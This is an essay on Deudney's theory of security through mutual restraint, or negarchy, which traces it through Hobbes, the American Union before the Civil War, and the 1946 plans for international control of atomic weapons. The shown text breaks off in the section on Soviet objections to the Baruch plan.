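# Violence Interdependence and Negarchy: Security through Mutual Restraint without a World Sovereign

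## Anarchy, hierarchy and mutual restraint

Republican security theory is about how people can protect themselves from violence by their neighbours or their rulers. Its adherents fear living with no authority over people who can kill one another about as much as living under an authority that nobody can restrain. They look for safety in a third arrangement, in which the holders of power bind and check one another. "Republican" here refers to political associations based on popular sovereignty and mutual limits to power, from the Greek city-states onward, not to the American party.

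Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, gave the theory its present form. The central question of *Bounding Power* (Deudney 2007) is what kinds of political arrangements are necessary for security. He argues that security depends on whether violent power is restrained. Nuclear weapons made the question urgent, and writers on artificial intelligence have since taken it up. Much of the vocabulary is older and comes from Thomas Hobbes, but republicans reject his conclusion that security requires an absolute sovereign.

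### Hobbes's case for a sovereign

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes starts from the observation that although some people are stronger or cleverer than others, the weakest is strong enough to kill the strongest, either by stealth or by joining with others who are in the same danger. He calls this equality, and it is mostly equal vulnerability to being killed.

People of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want. When two of them want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies. Someone who plants a field or builds a good house must expect others to join forces to take it, and perhaps his liberty or his life as well. The new owners then face the same danger from others.

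This leads to what Hobbes calls diffidence, in the older sense of distrust. If a person cannot tell which of his neighbours will attack, his most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means mastering as many of them as he can, by force or trickery, until he sees no power left that could endanger him. Hobbes allows that many people would gladly stay within modest bounds. But they have to expand too, because some others enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires, and a person who only defends himself will not hold out against them for long. Hobbes lists two other causes of quarrel, competition for gain and the wish for reputation, but distrust is the one that draws in people who only want to be left alone.

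War in this condition need not involve much fighting. Hobbes compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. People are at war as long as they know that others are disposed to fight and have no assurance to the contrary. They do not farm, build, sail or study, because they cannot count on keeping the results. Hobbes ends this list with the famous line that life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short", and the poverty matters for what follows.

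Hobbes argues that people cannot end their conflict just by promising to stop, even though everyone fears death and reason suggests terms of peace that all could accept, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He also rejects three weaker arrangements. A small band cannot protect its members, because a few extra men on the other side decide the fight. A large crowd does no better if each member follows his own judgement, since they will disagree about how to use their strength and cancel one another out. An alliance for a single war falls apart once the common enemy has gone. Hobbes concludes that they must all confer their whole power on one man or one assembly, each giving up the right to govern himself on condition that the others do the same.

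In this formula the subjects promise one another. The sovereign they create promises nothing, and may use the strength of all as he thinks expedient. As the international relations scholar Hedley Bull (1981) points out in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, Hobbes still allows a subject to resist his own execution, and to submit to a foreign conqueror once his life is in the conqueror's hands. But these liberties apply only to a person already in mortal danger, and they don't restrain a sovereign beforehand. Republicans disagree with Hobbes here because governments, Deudney writes, "can themselves pose as severe a security threat" as the condition they replace.

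### From persons to states

Hobbes expected readers to doubt that anyone had ever lived like this. He asked them why they lock their doors and chests even where there are laws and public officers. He also pointed to civil wars and to kings, who have no common power over them and face one another "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours.

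The kings' situation is usually called anarchy, which means the absence of any authority above the actors. It does not mean disorder. Hikers who share a mountain hut out of reach of the police are in anarchy for the night, and they generally take turns at the stove. China and the United States are in anarchy because no court or police force can make them settle a dispute. Scholars use the term loosely. In *The discourse of anarchy in IR*, Donnelly (2015) examined 145 books on international relations published between 1895 and 1978 and found that anarchy was rarely a central concept in them. It became one only in the 1980s, still without an agreed definition. Donnelly adds that the effects scholars attribute to anarchy do not come from anarchy alone. He would rather return the concept to the background, while Deudney keeps it and asks what else has to be present for anarchy to be deadly.

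Scholars use the term "domestic analogy" for the inference from what individuals need in a state of nature to what states need among themselves. If individuals without a common power need a sovereign, the analogy suggests that states do too. In *The domestic analogy debate*, Suganami (2009) quotes Hans Morgenthau, a leading postwar realist, who called the transfer of domestic legal experience to international law "the main stock in trade of modern international thought". He also quotes the political theorist Charles Beitz, who thought in 1979 that no other device had shaped perceptions of international relations as thoroughly as the analogy between states and persons.

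Hobbes did not draw this inference. Just after comparing kings to gladiators, he explains that because kings "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects", their posture of war does not bring the misery that accompanies the liberty of individuals. An individual in the state of nature has to guard himself and has no time left to plough, but a kingdom can post some of its people at the frontier while the rest work. So kingdoms that are permanently at war, in Hobbes's sense, still have the agriculture, shipping and letters that individuals in the state of nature lack.

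Bull gives another reason that would fit Hobbes's premises. People set up a commonwealth partly to form a group large enough to resist attack from outside, and mankind as a whole has no outside enemy. He finds no sign that a covenant among sovereigns ever occurred to Hobbes. But Bull also notes that Hobbes releases subjects from obedience to a sovereign who can no longer protect them. If a new Alexander came close to ruling the world, and other governments could no longer protect anyone, a Hobbesian subject would seem bound to submit. Hobbes's theory therefore offers little reason to resist a world state, even though it doesn't call for one.

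Other readers think the comparison was poor from the start. Lechner, in *What Hobbes really thought about war*, argues that theorists who liken today's states to Hobbes's individuals misunderstand his state of nature and exaggerate how similar the two are. It helps to set the analogy out as an argument:

1. People who can kill one another, and who have no common power over them, cannot be secure.
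2. States can attack one another, and have no common power over them.
3. Therefore states cannot be secure without a common power.

The argument is weak where it moves from "kill" to "attack". A king in 1651 could attack a large neighbour in any year, but he could not destroy it in a single surprise attack. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how close an attack comes to destroying a state, which depends on distance, terrain and weapons. These factors differ between states, and some change over time.

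### Violence interdependence

Deudney calls this variable violence interdependence, the degree to which geography and technology allow actors in a given space to do each other violent harm. Two people who share a tent can kill each other more easily than two people who live in towns fifty miles apart. Violence interdependence does not depend on how the actors feel about each other. France and the United States could wreck each other's cities with nuclear weapons, although neither government wants to. In 1651, England and China had practically no means of hurting each other, and would have been just as safe if they had been enemies.

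In the interview *Theory Talk #60*, Deudney distinguishes four degrees of violence interdependence: absent, weak, strong and intense. He holds that anarchy is incompatible with security, and substantive government is necessary, only when violence interdependence is intense. He calls this combination a first anarchy. When violence interdependence between governments is weak or strong, he calls their situation a second anarchy. Life there can be nasty, but states survive without a government over them. People leave a first anarchy by setting up governments, which are then in a second anarchy with each other.

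This scheme depends mostly on the border between strong and intense violence interdependence, but Deudney gives no numbers for it in the interview. His argument could therefore become circular. If "intense" only meant "so high that anarchy becomes unbearable", his main claim would be true by definition and would explain nothing. The claim needs a measure of intensity that doesn't refer to security. Deudney begins to offer one when he contrasts settings where the means of violence are scarce and slow with settings where they are abundant and fast. An observer can estimate how much destruction an attacker can deliver, and how quickly, without first deciding whether anyone is safe.

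Violence interdependence is easily confused with trade interdependence, the more common meaning of the term. Trade interdependence measures what each side would lose if an exchange stopped, while violence interdependence measures what each could do to the other whether or not they exchange anything. The United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other despite trading little, whereas Japan and Chile trade a good deal but have little means of attacking each other across the Pacific. A government can also cut its dependence on foreign grain by stockpiling or growing its own, but it cannot move its cities out of missile range. Many writers infer that trading partners will hesitate to fight because they would lose income by breaking off. The essay *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR*, from E-International Relations, mentions critics who find Hobbes less relevant today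 because war has become so costly and the web of interdependence keeps growing. Deudney complains in the interview that realists study violence while liberals study interdependence that has nothing to do with violence, so neither group studies the two together.

Hobbes's remark about kings holds only if a fort can stop an attack on the people whose industry it protects. In 1651 it often could, or could at least delay an army for a season, so the domestic analogy was weak. A ballistic missile passes over the fort and reaches the workshops in about half an hour. The posture of war then no longer protects industry, which depends instead on the other side's restraint. This makes the analogy stronger, as does the growing fit between states and Hobbes's premise of equality, since a poor country with a few dozen warheads could destroy the largest cities of a rich one.

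Even with nuclear weapons, the analogy between states and individuals in Hobbes's state of nature is not exact. A murdered man cannot strike back, but a state that has lost its cities may still be able to retaliate from submarines at sea. This weakens Hobbes's case for striking first, which depends on the first blow removing the danger. Defenders of nuclear deterrence conclude from this difference that nuclear-armed states can remain in anarchy.

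### What could replace a first anarchy

If they are wrong, people in separate states need some government over their means of violence. Hobbes recognised one kind, which Deudney calls hierarchy, where order comes from subordination to a ruler whose power nothing effectively checks. A neighbourhood is a hierarchy if a gang boss settles every quarrel and nobody can challenge him. An ordinary firm is not a hierarchy in this strict sense, because employees can resign or go to court. The Soviet Union's control of Hungary is an example among states. When a Hungarian government announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet army removed that government.

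Deudney coined the word negarchy for the alternative, an order in which mutual restraints prevent both anarchy and hierarchy. Many bank deposit boxes work in a similar way. They open only with the customer's key and the bank's key together, so neither party can empty the box alone, and neither commands the other. Deudney's main international example is the American Union before the Civil War, whose member states bound one another through a common constitution.

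Deudney places anarchy, hierarchy and negarchy at the three corners of a triangle, rather than placing negarchy halfway along a line between the other two. On a line, any gain in order would require more subordination, so a union of states could become safer only by becoming more like an empire. The triangle allows for the union's members to tighten the restraints on one another without moving closer to having a ruler. He also thinks anarchy and hierarchy have more in common than a line would suggest, because neither adequately restrains violence against the human body.

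Negarchy differs from an ordinary balance of power in that institutions maintain the checks. Both rely on the strong checking the strong, and Deudney even describes negarchy as "balances all the way up and down". But in a balance without such institutions, each state arms and picks allies for its own purposes, and the restraint on the others is a by-product that lasts only while their strengths happen to balance. Any state may rearm or change sides, and nothing ensures that the others find out promptly. Nor does the balance necessarily protect its members. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept theirs partly by dividing Poland among themselves until none was left. In a negarchy, the parties have agreed on what none of them may do alone, and they have given one another the means to notice and block a violation. Like the two-key rule for a deposit box, these checks do not require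 the parties to be equally strong.

Hobbes would have answered that binding restraints are covenants, and that someone must have the force to uphold them. If every party keeps its own arms, they return to the state of war, and if they hand all their arms to one party, they have a sovereign. A defender of negarchy has to describe a way of dividing armed power that enforces the covenant without the quarrels Hobbes expected from any multitude without a single judgement. A defender of the sovereign has a different difficulty, which grows with scale. The subject of a failing or murderous king could at least hope for protection from another king, but under a world sovereign there would be no other.

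Both worries appear in the debate about nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney (2024) asks what political arrangements are needed to preserve security and liberty in the nuclear era. He reports that, among those who think the state system itself has to change, some want a world government or a world state. Others reject any world institution built like a state because they fear it would decay into a despotism that people could hardly check. Both groups agree that states have become vulnerable to one another as Hobbes's individuals were, but they disagree about whether people in separate states who can destroy one another need a sovereign over them all or restraints by which they bind one another.

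## Restraint among republics and the American Union before 1861

Republicans faced this choice long before nuclear weapons, and they often discussed Rome. The Roman Republic divided power at home. Its two consuls held office for a year and could veto each other, and its ten tribunes could block measures on behalf of the common people. Most soldiers were citizens who owned land and returned to it after a campaign.

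By conquering Italy, then Carthage and the Greek kingdoms, the Romans removed nearly every enemy who could have threatened the city. But the conquests required armies that stayed abroad for years. Montesquieu, the French jurist whom the American founders often cited, wrote in his history of Rome's rise and decline (1734) that soldiers posted beyond the Alps and across the sea gradually stopped thinking as citizens and looked to their general for everything. Generals who controlled whole armies and kingdoms, he wrote, would no longer obey. Sulla led his legions against Rome in 88 BC and Caesar in 49 BC, and by 27 BC Augustus ruled alone.

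Montesquieu later generalized the problem, arguing that foreign powers destroy small republics and an internal defect destroys large ones. Rome had escaped anarchy among the Italian cities by ruling over them, but the armies that made this possible then imposed hierarchy on Rome itself.

### Confederate republics and the "republic" of Europe

Montesquieu's remedy, in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), was the confederate republic, in which several small republics join for defence while each keeps its own government. Together they are strong enough to resist a foreign army. Montesquieu thought the arrangement would also protect liberty within the confederation, because a would-be usurper is unlikely to have the same standing in every member state. If he becomes too powerful in one, the others will be alarmed, and if he seizes one, the rest will still have forces he does not control.

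Montesquieu said less about how the members would make one another pay and fight. The Dutch republic, one of his examples, generally needed the consent of all seven provinces to go to war or impose a new tax, and Holland alone paid more than half of the common budget.

Other eighteenth-century writers thought Europe as a whole already resembled a republic. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel (1758) called it "a kind of republic", whose independent members had a common interest in order and liberty, and Voltaire used much the same phrase. They meant that no ruler could dominate the rest, not that Europe had a common government. Montesquieu attributed this largely to terrain, since mountains and rivers divided Europe into medium-sized states, while the great plains of Asia favoured vast empires. States also formed alliances to prevent such domination, as when England, the Dutch and Austria combined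 against Louis XIV.

The Carnegie Council review of *Bounding Power* distinguishes restraints on violence that come from circumstances, such as a mountain range or a lack of advanced weapons, from those that people have to build. Europe's restraints came largely from circumstances, and Napoleon's conscript armies showed after 1800 how far these could change. The balance of power had not saved Poland, nor did it help the subjects of absolute kings, who could justify large armies by pointing to dangerous neighbours.

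### Why the American states united

The thirteen American colonies broke with Britain in 1776 and declared themselves "Free and Independent States", with full power to levy war and contract alliances (Declaration of Independence, reprinted in AEI's *The American Revolution and America's Role in the World*). Their first union, under the Articles of Confederation of 1781, was formally a league of independent states. According to *Theories of the Union*, Congress nonetheless acted as a real government in the matters submitted to it, and the states were never quite complete states. But Congress could only ask the states for money and men. Settlers from Connecticut and Pennsylvania fought over the Wyoming Valley, which both states claimed. When indebted farmers in Massachusetts rebelled in 1786, local militiamen refused to suppress them, and Boston merchants had to pay for an army.

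The new Constitution followed in 1787. In *The Philadelphian system*, Deudney (1995) argues that the Union it created was neither a real state, since it had no monopoly of legitimate violence, nor a state system, since its members had too little autonomy. His main evidence for what its designers intended is *The Federalist*, a series of essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 under the name Publius. Deudney objects that many twentieth-century readers, who took Madison's tenth essay as a defence of property against the majority, ignored the argument about security that runs through the first fourteen essays.

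Jay begins with foreign danger, expecting separate American confederacies to ally with rival European powers and so import their wars. The fear was realistic, since influential people in Vermont, which joined the Union only in 1791, had discussed becoming a British protectorate. Hamilton then turns to war between the states themselves. Craninckx (2023), in *A More Perfect Union*, sorts the quarrels the Federalists expected into commerce, territory, debt and geography. Hamilton expects republics to fight each other too, because their citizens are as ambitious and vindictive as anyone else.

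His eighth essay explains how such wars would go. In Europe, chains of fortresses slowed invaders, so armies spent their campaigns taking and retaking towns and seldom conquered a country. The American states had no fortresses on their shared borders, so a populous state could quickly overrun a smaller neighbour, though it would have trouble keeping what it took. The smaller states would therefore build forts, keep standing armies and strengthen their executives, and the larger ones would have to copy them. Americans would soon have the military establishments of the Old World, because people in constant danger become "willing to run the risk of being less free".

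Hamilton's argument resembles Hobbes's argument about distrust, but Hamilton adds that the arms would endanger the people they were meant to protect. His counterexample is Britain, where the sea and the navy made a large army unnecessary. The Atlantic could do the same for Americans only if they were no danger to one another. In Deudney's terms, violence interdependence was low between America and Europe but high enough among the states to threaten their liberty.

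Opponents of the Constitution replied that a republic of this size would end as Rome's had. Hamilton answered by quoting at length Montesquieu's passage on confederate republics. In the tenth essay, Madison argued that size was an advantage, because a large republic contains so many interests that none is likely to gather a majority and oppress the rest. In the fourteenth, he added that a large republic works through representatives, and that delegates from the most distant states had been travelling to Congress for years. His argument in the tenth essay depends on there being many factions, and the Union later lost that protection.

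### Who held the arms

*Refreshing and Disturbing*, a Law & Liberty review of a book on Thucydides and *The Federalist*, points out that Publius had to create enough power to prevent war among the states before he could limit that power. The Constitution let Congress raise an army but not fund it for more than two years at a time. Congress declared war, and the president commanded the armed forces. The states needed the consent of Congress to keep troops in peacetime, and to go to war unless they had been invaded or were about to be.

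The states kept their militias, which under a 1792 law consisted of free white men aged 18 to 45 who supplied their own muskets. Williams notes with some discomfort in *Civic Republicanism and the Citizen Militia* that republicans had long valued an armed citizenry. Congress set the rules for organising and training the militia, and could call it out to enforce federal law, suppress insurrection or repel invasion. The states appointed the officers and carried out the training, so neither level of government could easily use the force without the other.

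Henigan (1991), in *Arms, Anarchy and the Second Amendment*, writes that the Framers saw the militia of ordinary citizens as a check on a professional federal army. In Federalist No. 46, Madison assumed that a country could support at most one soldier for every hundred inhabitants, which limited the United States to an army of 25,000 or 30,000 men. The states could oppose it with nearly half a million armed citizens under their own officers. Madison's comparison overstates the militia's strength, since militiamen often ran from trained regulars during the Revolution. But an army that small could hardly have occupied thirteen states even if it won its battles.

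In 1794 farmers in western Pennsylvania took up arms against a federal tax on whiskey. President Washington had few regulars to spare, so he called out nearly 13,000 militiamen from four states, and the resistance collapsed. But in 1812 the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut opposed the war with Britain and refused to provide the militia that President Madison requested. Madison had recommended this division of force between the states and the federal government in 1788, and it left his invasion of Canada short of men. The federal army was still small in 1860, with about 16,000 soldiers in a country of 31 million people.

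### Sovereignty and the mutual checks

Hobbes had denied that there could be a mixed state, and William Blackstone, the leading English legal writer of the founders' time, agreed that every state must have one supreme and uncontrolled authority. Deudney replies by separating sovereignty, the ultimate source of legitimate power, from authority, the exercise of that power. In the Union, the people kept sovereignty and lent portions of authority to the federal government and the states, so no government there was sovereign. Deudney calls this people "recessed" because it holds the ultimate power but does not govern from day to day. *America's Relation to World Order* (2018) similarly argues that the federal government cannot determine the extent of its own powers, and connects this with the unusual influence of American courts.

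Madison's Federalist No. 39 shows how thoroughly the designers mixed the state and national levels of government. The people ratified the Constitution, but state by state. They elected the House of Representatives, while the state legislatures chose the Senate, in which every state had two votes. The federal government could act directly on individuals, but only on subjects listed in the Constitution, and the states kept authority over the rest.

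Acting on individuals was also the Federalists' answer to Hobbes's point that covenants need a sword. Under the Articles, if a state ignored its requests, Congress could have coerced it only by making war on it. Under the Constitution, a marshal could arrest a single smuggler and a federal court could try him. The Union therefore needed much less force to deal with ordinary disobedience than a league would have needed.

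A whole state could still resist. In 1832 South Carolina declared a federal tariff void within its borders and began to raise volunteers. President Andrew Jackson threatened to use the army, and Congress authorised him to do so but also lowered the tariff. No other state had joined South Carolina, and it withdrew its measure. The federal government had enough force to make defiance dangerous for a single state, but not enough to ignore that state's complaint.

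A coalition of states could still have taken control of the central government and used it against the others. Politicians from the slave states feared this most, as their states were losing ground in the House to the faster-growing North. They relied on the Senate, where Congress kept the numbers of free and slave states about equal for a generation by admitting new states in pairs, one of each. Maine (1820) was paired with Missouri (1821), and Arkansas (1836) with Michigan (1837). In *The Philadelphian system*, Deudney treats this as a balance of power inside the Union and, following the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, notes how much the sectional compromises resembled European treaties.

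### Europe, the Union and the unitary state compared

In *Binding sovereigns*, a chapter first printed in 1996, Deudney describes the European or "Westphalian" system as hierarchy inside each state and anarchy between states. Any order between states comes mainly from mutual recognition and the balance of power. The table compares the American Union with this system and with a unitary state such as Napoleonic France.

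| Feature | European state system | American Union to 1861 | Unitary state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of arms | Each state for itself | A small federal army and the state militias | The central government |
| Final authority | Each state in its own territory | The people, who lend limited powers to two levels of government | The central government |
| War between members | Lawful and common | Unlawful except against an invader | Counts as rebellion |
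| Check on the strongest | Terrain and shifting alliances | Militias, courts, the Senate and the sectional balance | Little, unless its own constitution limits it |
| New territory | The conqueror's possession | Territories that settlers could turn into equal states | Provinces under the centre |
| Leaving | Nothing to leave | Unsettled | Only by successful revolt |

The Americans' policy on new territory responded directly to Rome's example. Under the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, a territory with enough free inhabitants could join the Union on equal terms with the original states. Expansion would add voting members to the Union, and the country would not need permanent provinces where a general like Caesar could build an army loyal to himself. This worked quite well for the settlers, and no American general used a frontier army to seize the government.

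### The breakdown of 1861

The sectional balance depended on a supply of both new free states and new slave states. In 1850 Congress admitted California as a free state with no slave state to match it, which left sixteen free states and fifteen slave states. Four years later it lifted the ban on slavery in the territory that included Kansas and let the settlers there decide the question, and armed bands from both sides tried to settle it by force. Minnesota and Oregon joined as free states in 1858 and 1859. Deudney notes that the South then seemed unable to recover its position without expanding into the Caribbean. In November 1860 Abraham Lincoln, who opposed any extension of slavery, won the presidency without carrying any slave state.

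Seven states declared that they had left the Union before Lincoln took office. They took over federal forts and arsenals, and in April 1861 their forces bombarded Fort Sumter in Charleston harbour. Lincoln called for 75,000 militiamen, and four more states left. Historians estimate that the war that followed killed between 620,000 and 750,000 people.

Craninckx observes that the founders had never settled whether a state could leave the Union. By the 1830s there were two rival answers. John C. Calhoun of South Carolina held that the people of each state had remained sovereign, which implied that they could withdraw. Daniel Webster of Massachusetts placed sovereignty in the national majority. Deudney regards both positions as challenges to Publius's design. Calhoun's would have returned the states to something close to anarchy, and Webster's would have allowed a national majority to rule with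 fewer checks.

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes blames the English civil war on the belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared the sovereign powers. If he is right, dividing power only postpones the decision about who has final authority, and the parties eventually fight over it. Some details of the Union's breakdown in 1861 support him. The militias that Madison had counted on to resist a federal tyrant gave the seceding states companies and officers to start with. The governor of Virginia refused Lincoln's call for troops, much as New England governors had refused Madison's.

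But a civil war alone cannot show that a single ruler is safer, because countries with a single ruler have civil wars too. An emperor governed China when the Taiping rebellion began in 1850, and by common estimates at least twenty million people died in it. The Union's members also went more than seventy years without a war between them. That may be because states with so much land and so few people had little to fight about. Spain's former colonies in South America are a rough test of this, since they also had plenty of land, as well as a common language and religion. They became separate republics, and several of them fought one another within a generation. They differed from the United States in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that the Union contributed something to the peace.

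The Civil War more plausibly shows what mutual restraint needs. One requirement is the variety of factions Madison described. Tariffs, banks and western land had divided Americans along different lines, so opponents on one question were often allies on the next. Slavery increasingly sorted the states into two blocs, so every new state counted as a gain for one and a loss for the other. Another requirement is an agreed rule about leaving the Union. Without one, both sides could believe they were defending the Constitution.

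*The Long View*, a blogger's review of *Bounding Power*, suggests a third. Older republicans insisted on civic virtue, according to an essay on Publius in The New York Review of Books, but Deudney thinks modern republics can rely on procedures instead. The reviewer calls this "almost certainly a grave error", since checks and balances assume honest and public-spirited officials, and many failed states have had splendid constitutions. Mexico's federal constitution of 1824 owed much to the American one, and the country's leaders abandoned it about a decade later. But lack of public spirit doesn't explain 1861 very well, because many leaders on both sides were devoted to their public duty as they saw it and disagreed about which public they owed it to.

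If defenders of negarchy can explain every failure by naming a missing condition afterward, no failure will ever count against it. In this case, one condition was on record beforehand. In June 1787, Madison told the Constitutional Convention that the main division of interest was between states with slaves and states without them, rather than between large and small states. Anyone who combined this remark with Federalist No. 10 could have predicted trouble if that division came to dominate the others.

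The war therefore refutes the claim that well-designed checks will maintain themselves whatever the members are like. It gives less support to Hobbes's alternative of a sovereign. The Southern states would hardly have accepted a sovereign able to abolish slavery in 1787, so without the Union there would probably have been two or more American confederacies with armed borders. The war also changed the Union, as the federal government introduced conscription and an income tax and destroyed the armed independence of the states. Deudney dates the rise of a real American state from these years.

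### Slavery, conquest and empire

If the Union was possible only because it left slavery alone, it is a troubling model of security. The United States had about 700,000 slaves in 1790 and almost four million in 1860. The Constitution counted three-fifths of them when allotting House seats to the states, and required free states to return those who escaped. Southern militiamen served in patrols that hunted runaways, and the promise of federal help against "domestic violence" covered slave revolts. A check on the central government can protect a planter's power over his slaves as well as a citizen's liberty. Deudney quotes Calhoun's principle that it is "the negative power which makes the constitution, and the positive which makes the government", and Calhoun wanted each major interest to have a veto largely to protect slavery.

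The Union also treated people on its frontiers harshly. In the 1830s the federal government forced some 16,000 Cherokees west from their lands in the Southeast, and about 4,000 died. After the war of 1846 to 1848, the United States took roughly half of Mexico's territory. *Republicanism within IR* (2019) draws on these facts to argue that republics have regularly secured liberty for their citizens by dominating people outside the citizen body, and that admirers of the American founding, including Deudney, leave this out. Deudney has called slavery a relic of pre-liberal society, but the article treats both slavery and westward conquest as part of how republican liberty developed.

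A defender can concede the facts, as Deudney partly does. In a note to *The Philadelphian system* he writes that many Native peoples had extensive participatory democracy, and that American aggression against them casts doubt on the idea that democracies do not fight one another. The defender can then point out that slavery violates the principles of republican security theory. A plantation was a hierarchy in the strict sense, because nothing effectively checked the owner's power over the people he held. Slaves and Cherokees had no part in the system of mutual restraints, so under the theory one would expect them to be insecure. On this reading the Union was a negarchy among the governments of free white men. That preserves the theory but weakens the example, which then shows only that the restraints protected those who were party to them.

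The restraint among the member states depended in part on the domination of everyone else. The states could not have agreed on the Constitution without concessions to slaveholders, and maintaining the balance in the Senate required a steady supply of land. Deudney remarks that Americans avoided the popular imperialism of ancient Athens because they could satisfy their demand for land through migration and purchase, but they bought the land from France and Spain while other people were living on it. Yet expansion also did more than anything else to break the Union, because the quarrel that led to war was about slavery in territory acquired from France and Mexico.

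Switzerland is better evidence than the United States after 1865, which by Deudney's account was no longer a Philadelphian system. The Swiss cantons fought a civil war of less than a month in 1847 and the next year wrote a federal constitution, which forbade the federal government to keep a standing army and allowed no canton more than 300 permanent troops without federal permission. The Swiss maintained this division of force for decades without slaves or a frontier to settle, although they had the advantages of a small, mountainous country and neighbours who mostly preferred them neutral.

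## The failed attempt at international control of atomic weapons, 1945 to 1962

Dividing atomic bombs safely among many governments is harder than dividing soldiers, as the American and Swiss federations did. Madison could rely on the militias to outnumber a federal army, but on 6 August 1945 a single American aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima with one bomb. The following January, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1946), the heads of the American armed services, advised that a relatively small number of bombs could kill millions of people and that no defence they could foresee would guarantee protection.

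In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada proposed that a United Nations commission work out controls on atomic weapons. Their declaration called for control in separate stages. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, drafted most of it, according to the US Department of Energy. The Soviet government agreed in December to set up the commission.

Nobody knew how long the Anglo-American lead in atomic weapons would last. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Bush and his colleague James Conant expected it to be gone within three or four years. The Joint Chiefs thought another great power would need five to seven years to build a bomb if it could buy specialised equipment abroad, and fifteen to twenty if it could not. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so Bush and Conant were nearly right.

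### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that prepared the American position. Its five consultants included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency. Historians call the resulting document, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

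The consultants first tried to design a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and send inspectors to enforce it. They gave this up because nuclear power and bombs require mostly the same mines, reactors and separation plants, so an inspector would have to work out what the owners meant to do with the product. Guarding a single uranium separation plant against diversion might take 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individual scientists as well as on meters and accounts. Able people would not want the job, and those who took it would fall behind the science. The consultants wrote that "one cannot look intelligently for a factory" whose design principle one has never heard of.

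They also saw that a government might cheat even if it had no wish to attack. If it suspected that a rival was secretly building bombs, it would have a strong motive to start its own secret programme. Hobbes had described the same kind of distrust.

The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could make bomb material. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, since otherwise it might not recognise a new route to a bomb. Governments and companies could still be licensed to run research reactors, produce medical isotopes and eventually generate power, with fuel "denatured" to make it hard to use in weapons.

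This made violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine was a violation whatever its stated purpose, and inspectors would no longer have to judge intentions. The consultants conceded that a government could hide one installation, but thought it could not hide a whole programme, from the mine to the bomb.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report did not expect the Authority to defend its own plants, and held that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. Instead, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others could take over those on theirs. The plan gave a single body ownership of the dangerous materials, but its arrangement for controlling force was close to what Deudney calls negarchy. The Authority would have had no army, and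 the member states would have kept the power to retaliate.

The United States would have given up its monopoly gradually. The Authority would begin with raw materials, move on to production plants, and learn how to build a bomb only at the end. The plan required the United States to stop making bombs but left the date to later negotiation. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures, which were needed to discuss the plan at all, might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year program by as much as a year.

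The consultants thought that people might never learn to release energy by fusing hydrogen, as the sun does, but the United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952. This did limited damage to the plan, because hydrogen bombs still need a fission explosion to set them off, which requires uranium or the plutonium made from it.

### What Baruch changed

Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN commission. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority and most of its powers. His main additions concerned punishment. He wanted penalties fixed in advance for making or holding a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. The UN Charter allowed each of the five permanent members of the Security Council to veto such penalties, so Baruch demanded that there be "no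 veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

His reason was that, by his estimate, a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Lilienthal's group had said little about what other nations should do in those months beyond taking "appropriate action". The Joint Chiefs had already written in January that sanctions were as vital as inspection and that the veto would probably prevent the United Nations from applying them.

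Baruch's speech does not quite support the claim, often made by historians, that he changed the order of disclosure to suit the United States. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* claims that Washington would now hand over no material or information until a thorough system of inspection was complete. But Baruch offered at once the information that delegates needed to understand the proposal, with more to follow when the treaty was ratified and again when the Authority began work. This schedule was close to the consultants' own. Baruch was stricter about the bombs themselves. The consultants had left open when production should stop, whereas he promised to stop it, and to dispose of the existing bombs, only after the controls were working and the punishments were in place.

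His own delegation had not settled what should happen after that. According to a US State Department record, his associate John Hancock said they had not decided whether there should be any atomic bombs anywhere in the world. If there were none, it was unclear how anyone would deal with a violator. The Joint Chiefs had considered giving the Security Council a stock of bombs, but the Council had no secure territory to keep them on, and any host country could seize them. Spreading the bombs among several countries would give each one the means for a surprise attack. An earlier plan for international forces had run into similar trouble. The review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), which discusses Waqar Zaidi's history of these schemes, describes how proposals for an international air force were reduced during the war to a promise that states would lend troops to the Security Council.

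### Why Moscow and Washington refused

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko made a counter-proposal. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that it would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required the destruction of existing stocks. Only the United States had any at the time. The Soviet government also opposed giving up its veto and, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, placing its domestic plants under international control.

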